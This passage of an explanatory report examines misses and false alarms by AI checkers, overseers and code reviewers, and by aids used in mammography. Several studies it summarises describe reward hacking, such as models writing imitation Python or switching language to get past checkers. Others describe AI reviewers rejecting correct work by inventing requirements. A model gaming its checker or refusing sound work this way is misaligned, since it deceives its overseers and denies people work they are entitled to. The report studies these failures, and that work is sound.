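The formula assumes that whoever decides to make a complaint considers its effects on everyone involved. This often isn't true of people who send AI-written bug reports to open-source projects. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws. Someone who sent an AI-written report could earn money if it was right and lost almost nothing if it was wrong, while curl's maintainers had to spend time checking it.

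In the early years of curl's bug bounty programme, over 15% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 under 5% did, according to Chiang (2026) in *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口*, a Chinese-language column on how open-source projects are restricting outside contributions. At 15%, maintainers check about seven reports for each real vulnerability, and at 5% they check 20. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent them.

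The false reports have since nearly disappeared, according to curl's lead developer (Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*). Most AI-assisted reports are now accurate, but they are numerous, run to hundreds of lines and often present an ordinary bug as a vulnerability. Checking one takes hours to days, and better reports take longer, according to his slides for a talk that month (Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). So the main burden has shifted from false alarms to checking mostly accurate reports. Bad reports may not have declined as much at other projects. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz (2026)) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which large projects were hit hardest and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern.

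Automation can reduce the work of checking. Curl's maintainers don't look at a proposed code change until it has passed about 200 automated jobs, and Chiang notes that such proposals haven't become a problem for them. Senders can also check their reports before submitting them. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used AI agents to try to refute about 171 suspected bugs and discarded roughly 79% of them before telling any maintainers. Argument alone didn't always catch mistakes. Ten AI reviewers unanimously endorsed a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL that didn't exist, and only running a test exposed the error.

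### Checkers used in training

False alarms matter less when an automatic checker scores a model's answers during training, because nobody has to read its complaints. Trębacz and colleagues consider over-sensitivity acceptable in such a checker. In the formula, V falls because it covers only some computing time, and A falls because one wrongly rejected answer does little damage. With S = 10, V = 0.1 and A = 0.5, the threshold is only 0.06. A missed error is more serious, because training then rewards the model for making it.

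*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains why false alarms can do so little harm. In the training method it analyses, a model writes several answers to the same question and a checker accepts or rejects each one. Training then raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average. The checker accepts a correct answer with probability 1 − F and a wrong one with probability 1 − H. These probabilities differ by H − F, known as Youden's J. If J is positive, correct answers score higher on average than wrong ones, and training moves in the right direction, though more slowly than with a perfect checker.

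A checker that rejects 95% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones has a J of 0.55, while one that rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones has a J of 0.50. Programmers would probably stop using the first as a reviewer, but by this measure it's slightly better for training.

Checkers with the same J can still affect a model's score differently. In the code-writing experiments by Rad and colleagues, with J at 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when the checker's errors were mostly false alarms and 14.6 when they were mostly misses, compared with 20.8 with an accurate checker. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that the harm from a faulty checker depends less on how often it makes mistakes than on whether the model can learn to exploit them.

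Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with arithmetic problems in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call a wrongly accepted answer a false positive and a wrongly rejected one a false negative; in error detection, these are a miss and a false alarm. One checker accepted every answer that contained the word "python". A model trained with it learned to write imitation Python code followed by an arbitrary number, and got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker.

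False alarms were much less damaging. A checker that rejected correct answers in a common format only delayed learning, because the model switched to another format. Even a checker that rejected everything in English didn't stop the models from improving. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another inserted repetitive English words that got past the language detector.

These workarounds also illustrate the main objection to over-sensitive checkers, which is that a model may learn to avoid their complaints in ways that make its work worse for people. The Chinese answers were correct, so an arithmetic test wouldn't count them as a problem, but someone who asked in English would. Trębacz and colleagues worry that a model trained to satisfy its checker will become overly cautious or adopt an odd style. For example, a checker that flags code for not handling imaginary errors could teach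 a model to fill its programs with unnecessary safeguards. This is one reason OpenAI separately trains the reviewer that people use.

Random false alarms don't create this incentive, because the model can't learn to avoid them. But AI reviewers' mistakes are often systematic, so a model could learn, for example, to satisfy invented requirements like those in Jin and Chen's study. False alarms can also be so concentrated that a checker rejects every answer in one subject, which gives the model no useful feedback there.

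The evidence that training tolerates noise comes mostly from experiments with random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the trained model's average score was within one percentage point of the score without noise, though the confidence intervals include losses of several points. The best score was 0.70 when a small language model checked the answers, compared with 0.90 with real tests. They also tried unequal rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, but say the results can't establish which kind of error developers should generally avoid.

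A planted-error study done before training can't show whether a checker is safe to train with, because training will change the model's answers. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, narrowing the range of wrong answers that a checker accepted made the final result worse. The narrower range lay entirely on one side of the correct answer, which probably taught the model to guess consistently too high or too low. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

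## AI reviewers that catch errors but reject correct work

AI models sometimes write checking programs that reject everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that AI models write to judge whether an AI agent has completed a task. Programs that rejected every test case, good or bad, accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. Those programs would have scored perfectly on a benchmark with only bad test cases.

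Most AI reviewers are less extreme, but many still reject a lot of correct work.

### Five overseers and 19 recommendations

Chen and colleagues asked five AI overseers to accept or reject recommendations like the one for a French restaurant in Nashville. They varied only whether each customer review had a label naming the restaurant and which account the overseer saw, supposedly from the assistant, of how it had checked its work. The overseer saw no account, a four-step summary, a walkthrough with each requirement marked as satisfied, or a longer walkthrough with an added claim that the assistant had double-checked one of the requirements. If the recommendation was flawed, the supposedly double-checked requirement was the one it broke.

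Each overseer judged the flawed and clean versions of all 19 tasks three times in each of the eight conditions. This produced 4,560 judgments, 4,551 of them readable. The table pools the five overseers' judgments with unlabelled reviews.

| Account | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 0.80 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
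| Walkthrough | 100% | 60% | 0.70 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walkthrough with double-check | 100% | 60% | 0.70 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The accounts made the overseers reject much more correct work. On a benchmark with only flawed recommendations, the accounts would have looked harmless, or even slightly helpful.

Chen and colleagues estimate that among 1,000 items, half of them flawed, the walkthrough prevents seven misses and adds 105 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio is very uncertain because the overseers missed only four flawed recommendations when they had no account. Even if all the judgments were independent, the true miss rate without an account could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.6%, which would give break-even ratios from about 55 to 6. The ratio also rises as flaws become rarer, reaching 135 if one item in ten is flawed.

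### Labels and differences between models

The false-alarm rates varied widely between overseers.

| Overseer | Unlabelled, no account | Unlabelled, longest account | Labelled, no account | Labelled, longest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two overseers were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. With unlabelled reviews, one's false-alarm rate rose from 22% to 30% and the other's from 26% to 37%. Chen and colleagues describe both as flat. Neither trend was statistically significant, but 19 tasks are too few to rule out a real increase of this size.

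Labelling the reviews cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons for false alarms were that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described, and adding labels eliminated this reason. Rejecting a recommendation you can't verify is arguably sensible, especially since the instructions told overseers to check claims against the evidence and let them only accept or reject. So the rise from 39% to 60% partly reflects a badly designed display.

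The labelled results are better evidence of excessive suspicion, because the three models in the table still raised more false alarms when the account was longer. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the model cited a requirement that no review confirmed. In most of the others, it cited evidence that seemed to count against the restaurant.

It is less clear which feature of the longer accounts causes this. Chen and colleagues argue that the claims of verification cause it, rather than the length, partly because Qwen rejected slightly more correct work with the ordinary walkthrough (98%) than with the longest account (96%). But that difference is one judgment out of 57. A better test would include a long account that makes no claims of verification.

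### Did the overseers' sensitivity stay the same?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts made the overseers more suspicious but no less able to detect errors. The evidence for increased suspicion is strong, but it is hard to tell from the verdicts whether detection got worse, because hit rates were so close to 100%.

With unlabelled reviews, the overseers missed four of 285 flawed recommendations when there was no account and none when there was the longest account. After the log-linear correction, this small difference becomes a large one on the z scale, with the z-score of the hit rate rising from 2.15 to 2.92. The apparent stability of d′ therefore depends on four judgments, because if the overseers had also missed four with the longest account, d′ would have fallen from 2.42 to about 1.90 instead of rising to 2.68.

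The same problem can make sensitivity appear to fall. Qwen's published false-alarm rates and values of c imply that it caught all 57 flawed recommendations both without an account and with the longest one. Its d′ still dropped from about 2.2 to 0.7, because its false-alarm rate rose while its hit rate was already 100%. But if its true d′ had stayed at 2.2 while its false-alarm rate rose to 96%, it would have missed fewer than one flawed recommendation in 10,000. It would almost certainly still have caught all 57, and the correction would have produced the same 0.7. In Hautus's 1995 simulations, this bias grew as raters objected more readily.

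Pooling the five overseers' results also makes d′ harder to interpret. A perfect score on 285 items gives a higher corrected z than a perfect score on 57, so the pooled d′ has a higher ceiling than each overseer's own. Pooling raters with different criteria also lowers d′, and the overseers' false-alarm rates were further apart with the longest account. Calculated from the published figures, the average of the five separate d′ values falls from about 2.4 to 2.0, while the pooled value rises from 2.42 to 2.68. Neither is clearly right. Hautus (1997), in *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data*, found that pooling is less biased when each person completes few trials and averaging is less biased when they complete many. The number of trials at which averaging becomes less biased depends on d′ and the raters' criteria.

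The reasons the overseers gave are better evidence here than d′. About 98% of hits named the requirement the recommendation broke, whichever account came with it. An overseer that rejected everything without understanding it would often name the wrong requirement; in the Nashville task, a guess would be right a third of the time. So the overseers as a group could still recognise these errors, though the errors were easy because the review that exposed them was always on the screen.

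Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had more data and hit rates further from 100%. They gave three open models both correct and flawed solutions to mathematics problems, and the models caught 90% to 97% of the 929 flawed ones. In some conditions, the model's context already showed it checking and repairing a different solution. This made the criterion more lenient in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, but no change in d′ was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

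Mazaheri and Mazaheri warn that sensitivity may still have changed. Random errors in H and F make the standard error of d′ twice that of c, because only the formula for c divides by two. A study can therefore detect a shift in the criterion but miss an equally large change in sensitivity.

### What harder errors would reveal

Suppose Chen and colleagues had planted errors that the overseers caught only 80% of the time without an account. With a false-alarm rate of 39%, sensitivity (d′) would be about 1.12. If false alarms then rose to 60% and sensitivity stayed the same, the hit rate should rise to about 91%. If the hit rate instead stayed at 80%, d′ would have fallen to 0.59. When hit rates are near 100%, we can't tell whether sensitivity stayed the same or fell.

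Harder tasks may also change the direction of the effect. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 models judged answers to questions about images. Adding a plain justification lowered the average share of wrong answers they rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of correct answers they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%. The criterion moved towards acceptance, with no clear average change in d′.

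With justifications, these judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but a benchmark with only wrong answers would have made them look much worse at detecting errors. The justifications made the judges more lenient, while the accounts in Chen's study made overseers stricter. The studies differ in their models, tasks, explanations and difficulty, so the reason for the opposite results is unclear.

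Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested newer models on errors that were hard to catch. The models reviewed 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's original tests, but Shen and colleagues classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests. The models ran at low, medium or high effort, and could read the code and run their own tests.

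| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes rejected | Correct changes rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 33% | 6% | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 55% | 6% | 0.74 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 22% | 6% | 0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium | 36% | 20% | 0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 49% | 11% | 0.69 |

These reviewers missed wrong changes far more often than they rejected correct ones, the reverse of the pattern in Chen's study. Opus caught more wrong changes at high effort with no more false alarms, which looks like a real gain in sensitivity. Haiku also caught more when moved from low to medium effort, but its false alarms rose so much that balanced accuracy didn't improve. Both changes would have looked like progress on a benchmark containing only wrong changes.

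But the reviewers may have been right to accept some of the changes labelled wrong. An AI coder judged that for 32 of the 55, the task may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Excluding all 32 leaves too few wrong changes to confirm that high effort helps Opus.

Hit rates can also suggest progress between model generations. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026), the share of document defects that Anthropic's models missed fell from 94.4% to 73.8% over five generations. False alarms on clean documents rose at the same time, and d′ stayed roughly flat.

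### Matched hardware designs

Mahmud's RTLReviewBench pairs each of its 114 buggy Verilog designs with a correct one for the same specification. In 97 pairs, the bug was a real mistake by an AI code generator, and in the other 17 an engineer planted it. The reviewer sees only one design at a time and can't run it.

The 12 models rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. The table shows six of the models, with d′ and c calculated from Mahmud's counts using the log-linear correction.

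| Reviewer | Bugs missed | Correct designs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 3.78 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 3.81 | −0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 3.73 | −0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 2.31 | −0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 1.80 | −1.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.85 | −0.20 |

GPT-4.1 rejected more than half of the correct designs and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected almost none, yet GPT-4.1 would rank higher on hit rate alone. Eleven of the 12 models caught at least 96% of the bugs, so they would look nearly equal on hit rate, although their false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%.

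The models often raised false alarms because they misunderstood Verilog's rules or invented requirements about timing or resets, much like the unstated requirements in Jin and Chen's study of Python code. All 12 models rejected one correct design, but that was because the reference design contradicted its own specification.

### Asking for reasons before the verdict

The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then a short reason. In 15 responses, the model gave one verdict and then reached the opposite one in its reasoning. Mahmud also tried a prompt that asked for a step-by-step check before the verdict, and three models improved significantly with it.

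| Model | Bugs missed, verdict first | Bugs missed, reasons first | Correct designs rejected, verdict first | Correct designs rejected, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 8.8% | 58.8% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 14.0% | 53.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 3.5% | 38.6% | 15.8% |

Someone who measured only the hit rate would have concluded that the new prompt made both GPT models worse and did not help Gemma. They would probably have discarded a change that raised accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points.

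However, accuracy can rise without better detection. GPT-4.1 mini's d′ rose only from about 1.79 to 1.95, so most of its accuracy gain probably came from a higher threshold for rejecting designs. GPT-4.1's d′ rose from 1.80 to 2.19, but with this many designs, that could also be due to chance. Gemma's rise from 2.05 to 2.75 is the most convincing, because Gemma rejected far fewer correct designs without missing more bugs.

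Mahmud tested the two parts of the new prompt separately on these models. Moving the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 points. Asking for a step-by-step check after the verdict lowered it by about 1 point, while doing both raised it by 13. This suggests that reasoning helps only if it comes before the verdict. In a separate test of three models, taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help, because each model gave at least 93% of designs the same verdict all five times.

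### Planted bugs that were too easy, and bugs that were not bugs

Researchers often create test bugs, called mutants, by automatically changing one operator or value in correct code. Mahmud compared mutants with real AI-written bugs in the same 42 designs. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only nine of 504 mutants (1.8%). The false-alarm rates were almost the same, at 22% and 21%, as expected, because both tests used the same correct designs.

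A catch-rate benchmark built from mutants would therefore have made the reviewers look safer than they were, and it would not have shown their false alarms. The size of the gap is uncertain because every model judged the same 42 designs, so the 504 judgments are not independent. Llama alone made nine of the misses on real bugs and four of the misses on mutants.

Errors in the answer key had the opposite effect. Mahmud originally had 120 pairs, but in six of them the "buggy" design had no logic error and failed its test only because of how the simulator handled timing or starting values. Models that accepted these designs were right, yet 59 such verdicts counted as misses under the answer key, as many as on the other 114 pairs combined. Keeping the six pairs would have raised the overall miss rate from 4.3% to 8.2%.

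## Does AI help people detect errors, or only make them readier to object?

AI critiques could raise the hit rate by helping raters notice errors they would otherwise miss, as developers hope, or by making raters think something must be wrong with the answer. AI overseers became more suspicious just from reading an assistant's account of how it had checked its work, and people may react to critiques similarly.

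Rater A rejects 60% of flawed items and 10% of clean ones. Suppose that A rejects 76% of the flawed items with help from an AI assistant. If A still rejects 10% of the clean items, d′ has risen from 1.53 to about 2.0, a real improvement in detection. If A now rejects 20% of them, d′ is still about 1.5, and A could have caught just as many errors without the assistant by rejecting items more readily.

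### An experiment that separates the two effects

The simplest suitable experiment randomly assigns raters to work with or without the AI and gives both groups flawed and clean items. This produces a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each group.

Studies are more informative when researchers also control the AI's advice. They can choose which complaints to show, so that the AI is right about some items and wrong about others. The two explanations then make different predictions.

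| Item | AI's complaint | If the AI helps people see errors | If the AI only makes people readier to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Names the planted error | More rejections | More rejections |
| Flawed | Alleges a false problem | Little change | More rejections, for the wrong reason |
| Clean | Alleges a false problem | Little change | More rejections |

A third possibility is that people copy the AI. Copying also increases rejections in all three rows, but it reduces them for items in which the AI reports nothing wrong, so the experiment should include such items. Someone who copies the AI will miss the errors it misses, even ones that unaided raters usually find.

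Another group of raters could work without AI but be told to find more problems. If they catch as many errors as the assisted group at the same false-alarm rate, the AI has added nothing beyond what the instructions achieve. Confidence ratings allow a similar comparison by showing how many errors the unaided raters would have caught with a more lenient criterion.

### Complaints about summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) came fairly close to this design. OpenAI contractors read a passage of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words and a summary of one aspect of it, and listed as many different complaints about the summary as they could. In one example, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the complaint is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

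For each question, three contractors worked alone and three had help from a language model. The model wrote eight complaints, and a program removed duplicates and ranked the rest by the model's own estimate of how helpful they were. The assisted contractors could add any of these to their list with a click and then edit them. There were three kinds of summary: one written by a model, one written honestly by a person, and one written by the same person to mislead, with a flaw that was hard to spot.

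Contractors made about 50% more complaints with the model's help. They took about as many complaints from the model as a contractor working alone made in total, so they evidently came up with fewer of their own. They edited only 15% of the complaints they took. Minor complaints increased the most, though contractors also reported more major and critical flaws.

Saunders and colleagues recognised that the contractors might be accepting invalid complaints. They therefore asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to record the intended flaw, check whether each contractor had found it, and judge whether each complaint was valid. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

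| Misleading summaries | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended flaws found | 27% | 45% | 1.67 |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.55 |
| Share of complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% | 0.97 |
| Invalid complaints per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 | 1.71 |

Dividing the number of valid complaints per summary by the share of complaints that were valid gives the total, and subtracting the valid complaints leaves the invalid ones. Without AI, the total is 0.62/0.73 = 0.85 complaints per summary, of which 0.23 were invalid. With AI, it is 0.96/0.71 = 1.35, of which 0.39 were invalid.

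With the model's help, contractors found 18 percentage points more of the planted errors. The standard error is about seven points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But invalid complaints grew in nearly the same proportion, so the share of complaints that were valid stayed about the same. This shows that contractors didn't start accepting complaints indiscriminately, but it doesn't show that they became better at telling flawed summaries from sound ones, because every misleading summary had a flaw.

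The extra complaints provide some evidence of a real gain in detection. AI assistance added about 0.50 complaints per summary, of which 0.34 (68%) were valid. If people had merely lowered their standards, the added complaints should have been weaker than the ones they were already making, but 68% is only slightly below the original 73%. The instructions also make lower standards a less likely explanation. They told everyone to list every complaint they could think of and set no time limit, so the contractors who worked alone had little reason to hold back.

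This evidence is weak, though. Nobody knows what share of complaints would have been valid if unassisted contractors had gone on to make 1.35 per summary. It might have dropped to 50%, which would mean the AI helped a lot, or it might have stayed near 70%. Complaints that the authors judged both valid and novel rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, which could easily be chance.

### What if some of the summaries were sound?

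Contractors criticised 54% of the model-written summaries without AI and 78% with it, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of these summaries were sound, but Saunders and colleagues didn't know which, so the figures don't show whether false alarms increased.

Suppose that 80% were flawed. Both of the following explanations fit the results.

| | H without AI | F without AI | H with AI | F with AI | d′ |
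|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection | 65% | 10% | 95% | 10% | 1.67 → 2.93 |
| Readier objection | 65% | 10% | 89% | 33% | 1.67 → 1.67 |

In both cases, contractors criticise 54% of all summaries without AI and 78% with it. The first case would be a large improvement, but in the second, AI would have more than tripled the false-alarm rate without changing sensitivity.

If more of the summaries were sound, some increase in false alarms would be hard to avoid. In another part of the study, contractors found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' answers. If 30% of the summaries here were sound, only 70% were flawed, so contractors who criticised 78% must have criticised at least 27% of the sound ones. But the 30% figure comes from people who had no AI help, and they probably missed some flaws.

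The display could also have encouraged false alarms. The model had to write complaints about every summary, including any that were perfect. Contractors could see its helpfulness scores, but the display never labeled a summary as fine.

Asking contractors to compare two answers would rule out the possibility that they are only readier to object. Saunders and colleagues tried this first but found it harder to work with. When McAleese and colleagues tried it, critiques made no significant difference.

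### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these did not involve code, its specialty. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. McAleese and colleagues report that in 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

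The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a test that didn't select answers this way. The difference therefore doesn't show that critiques helped people find four times as many bad answers.

Suppose second raters working alone would downgrade 60 of 1,000 supposedly flawless answers. If CriticGPT reports problems in 250 answers, including those 60, then raters would downgrade 24% of the 250 even if the critiques had no effect on anyone's judgement. CriticGPT would have helped by selecting which answers to review again. If it instead reports problems in all 1,000, contractors would downgrade 240 answers with critiques, compared with 60 without. The published percentages, 24% and 6%, are the same in both cases.

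A good choice of answers to recheck is useful in itself. McAleese and colleagues found that prioritizing answers whose critiques scored well with the reward model made contractors more likely to find a problem and reduced the rate of invented problems. So the scores gave some indication of which answers were bad.

Some of the lower ratings may also be wrong, since invented problems can mislead raters. A better test would use the answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem and show the critique to a random half of the second raters. An expert who hadn't seen the ratings could then decide which answers were bad. This would give hit and false-alarm rates for the same answers with and without critiques.

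### Two generations of mammography software

Researchers can measure both misses and false alarms in breast cancer screening, because doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. In an early example from screening, assistance mostly made people readier to object.

In 1998, US regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. By the end of 2002, seven of 43 facilities in three states had adopted it. The table shows their radiologists' rates before and after adoption, along with rates from a recent trial in Sweden. Its d′ and c values are calculated from the published rates.

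| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer recalled | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US facilities before the software | 80.4% | 9.8% | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| US facilities with the software | 84.0% | 12.8% | 2.13 | 0.07 |
| Sweden, standard reading | 73.8% | 1.5% | 2.81 | 0.77 |
| Sweden, reading with AI | 80.5% | 1.5% | 3.03 | 0.66 |

At the US facilities, d′ hardly changed while the criterion became more lenient. The biopsy rate rose by about 20%, but cancers found per 1,000 mammograms rose only from 4.15 to 4.20. The increase in the hit rate was modest and not statistically significant.

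The software's false marks help explain this result. The software put up to four marks on an average mammogram, and for each mark that pointed to a cancer, radiologists saw nearly 2,000 that didn't. A mark was therefore very weak evidence of cancer, but it still gave the radiologist a reason to worry.

A small gain or loss in sensitivity is still possible. Only 156 women with cancer had mammograms after the facilities adopted the software, so the change in d′ has a standard error of about 0.14. In an analysis of all 43 facilities, adjusted for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, the area under the ROC curve was 0.87 with the software and 0.92 without it. This would mean that the software made radiologists worse at finding cancer, but the facilities chose whether to adopt it, so unmeasured differences between them could explain some of the gap.

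The Swedish trial is much better evidence because it randomly assigned about 106,000 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI detected a larger share of cancers with no increase in false alarms. d′ improved by about 0.22, with a standard error of about 0.10, which a shift in criterion alone can't explain.

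The trial tested a whole screening procedure, though. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious findings for them, according to Lund University. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. The gain could come from the marks, the risk scores or using the second radiologist where it mattered most, so the trial doesn't show how much better an individual radiologist became at reading a given image.

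The Swedish hit rates also depend on cancers found after screening. With AI, 1.55 women per 1,000 were diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the hit rates, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. So for every 1,000 women, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers, but only 0.2 fewer were found later.

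Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. The comparison group therefore probably had about 1.2 additional cancers per 1,000 women that nobody found during the study, and the calculation counts those women as healthy. If it counted their cancers as misses, the hit rate without AI would be about 62% instead of 74%, and the AI's advantage would be larger. But some of the extra cancers may have been so slow-growing that finding them did no good.

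The Swedish results are more reassuring than the American ones about the kinds of cancer found. In Sweden, the hit rate rose for invasive cancer but not for cancer still confined to the milk ducts. With the older American software, detection of cancer confined to the ducts seemed to rise and detection of invasive cancer seemed to fall, though neither change was statistically significant.

### How an AI's verdict changes a person's criterion

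Robinson and Sorkin's 1985 **contingent criterion** model explains how an AI can improve a person's decisions even if the person becomes no better at seeing errors. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes the model as the usual account of how people use an automated aid that gives yes-or-no verdicts.

In this model, the AI gives its verdict first. The person then examines the item with a criterion that depends on what the AI said, lenient if it said "flawed" and strict if it said "fine". The person's own sensitivity stays the same throughout. If the AI and the person make independent mistakes, the rates for the two together are

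team H = H(AI) × H(person after "flawed") + [1 − H(AI)] × H(person after "fine")

team F = F(AI) × F(person after "flawed") + [1 − F(AI)] × F(person after "fine")

(Bartlett and McCarley's archived manuscript has a misprint in the second formula, where the person's false-alarm rate appears in the square brackets instead of the AI's.)

If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the person should object when the evidence from the item itself has a likelihood ratio above

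β = (1 − p) / p

where p is the chance that the item is flawed given the AI's verdict. The best criterion is again ln(β)/d′.

Suppose half the items are flawed and the AI rejects 80% of these and 20% of the clean ones. An item then has an 80% chance of being flawed if the AI rejects it and a 20% chance if the AI accepts it, so the best β is 0.25 for rejected items and 4 for accepted ones. For a person with a d′ of 1.5, the best criteria are −0.92 and 0.92 respectively. The table compares using these criteria with some other strategies that Bartlett and McCarley discuss, and with one in which the person reacts only to the AI's objections.

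| Strategy | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone, neutral criterion | 77% | 23% | 1.50 |
| AI alone | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Toss a coin when they disagree | 79% | 21% | 1.59 |
| More lenient after "flawed", neutral after "fine" | 92% | 30% | 1.92 |
| Object if either one objects | 95% | 38% | 1.99 |
| Best criterion after each verdict | 85% | 15% | 2.06 |

With the best criteria, the team has more hits and fewer false alarms than either member alone, but the person's ability to see errors is the same in every row. Becoming readier to object helps here because it happens mostly on flawed items.

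The fourth row may be closest to what happens with AI critiques, because a critic that always reports problems gives people no reason to be stricter about what they flag. Hits and false alarms both rise, as they did for the American radiologists, but in this example d′ rises too. So a rise in false alarms doesn't prove that assistance has failed.

People use such advice less efficiently than they could. Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether images of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with seven models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgements. People's d′ was closest to the predictions of the two least efficient models, and well below what was possible. Having the aid also report how strong the evidence was made little difference.

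One explanation is that people shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Another is that they defer completely to the aid on some items and ignore it on others. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested both on decisions based on numerical readings, at two levels of difficulty. A mixture of the two explanations fitted the data best.

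### When the AI shows where the problem is

A bare verdict mainly gives people a reason to change how readily they object. A complaint that identifies the problem can also help them see something they had overlooked. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports an experiment that helps separate these two effects.

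Participants had five seconds to decide whether a picture of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars showed a faulty bar. Before each picture, they learned whether a simulated AI system had classified the chocolate as faulty. In half the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers decided in advance when the AI would be right, when it would be wrong and when the box would mark the wrong bar.

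The table shows the error rates in the second of two experiments, which used only the type of fault that was hardest to see. Thirty people took part.

| What the AI got right or wrong | Trials | Errors with verdict only | Errors with verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault, box in the right place | 70 | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Found the fault, box in the wrong place | 15 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault, no box | 15 | 43.1% | 50.9% |
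| Correctly reported no fault, no box | 35 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Reported a fault in sound chocolate | 15 | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Combining these rates gives hit and false-alarm rates for each verdict, which show whether the boxes changed people's sensitivity or only their criterion.

| AI's verdict | Boxes available? | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | No | 68% | 9.5% | 1.78 | 0.42 |
| "Faulty" | Yes | 89% | 6.7% | 2.72 | 0.14 |
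| "Okay" | No | 57% | 2.8% | 2.08 | 0.87 |
| "Okay" | Yes | 49% | 2.2% | 1.99 | 1.02 |

Without boxes, people behaved much as the contingent criterion model predicts. They were readier to object after "faulty" than after "okay", while their sensitivity was roughly the same. The two criteria differed by about 0.45, only a third of what the formula gives for an AI with this record if misses and false alarms are equally harmful. However, nobody had told the participants how accurate the AI was.

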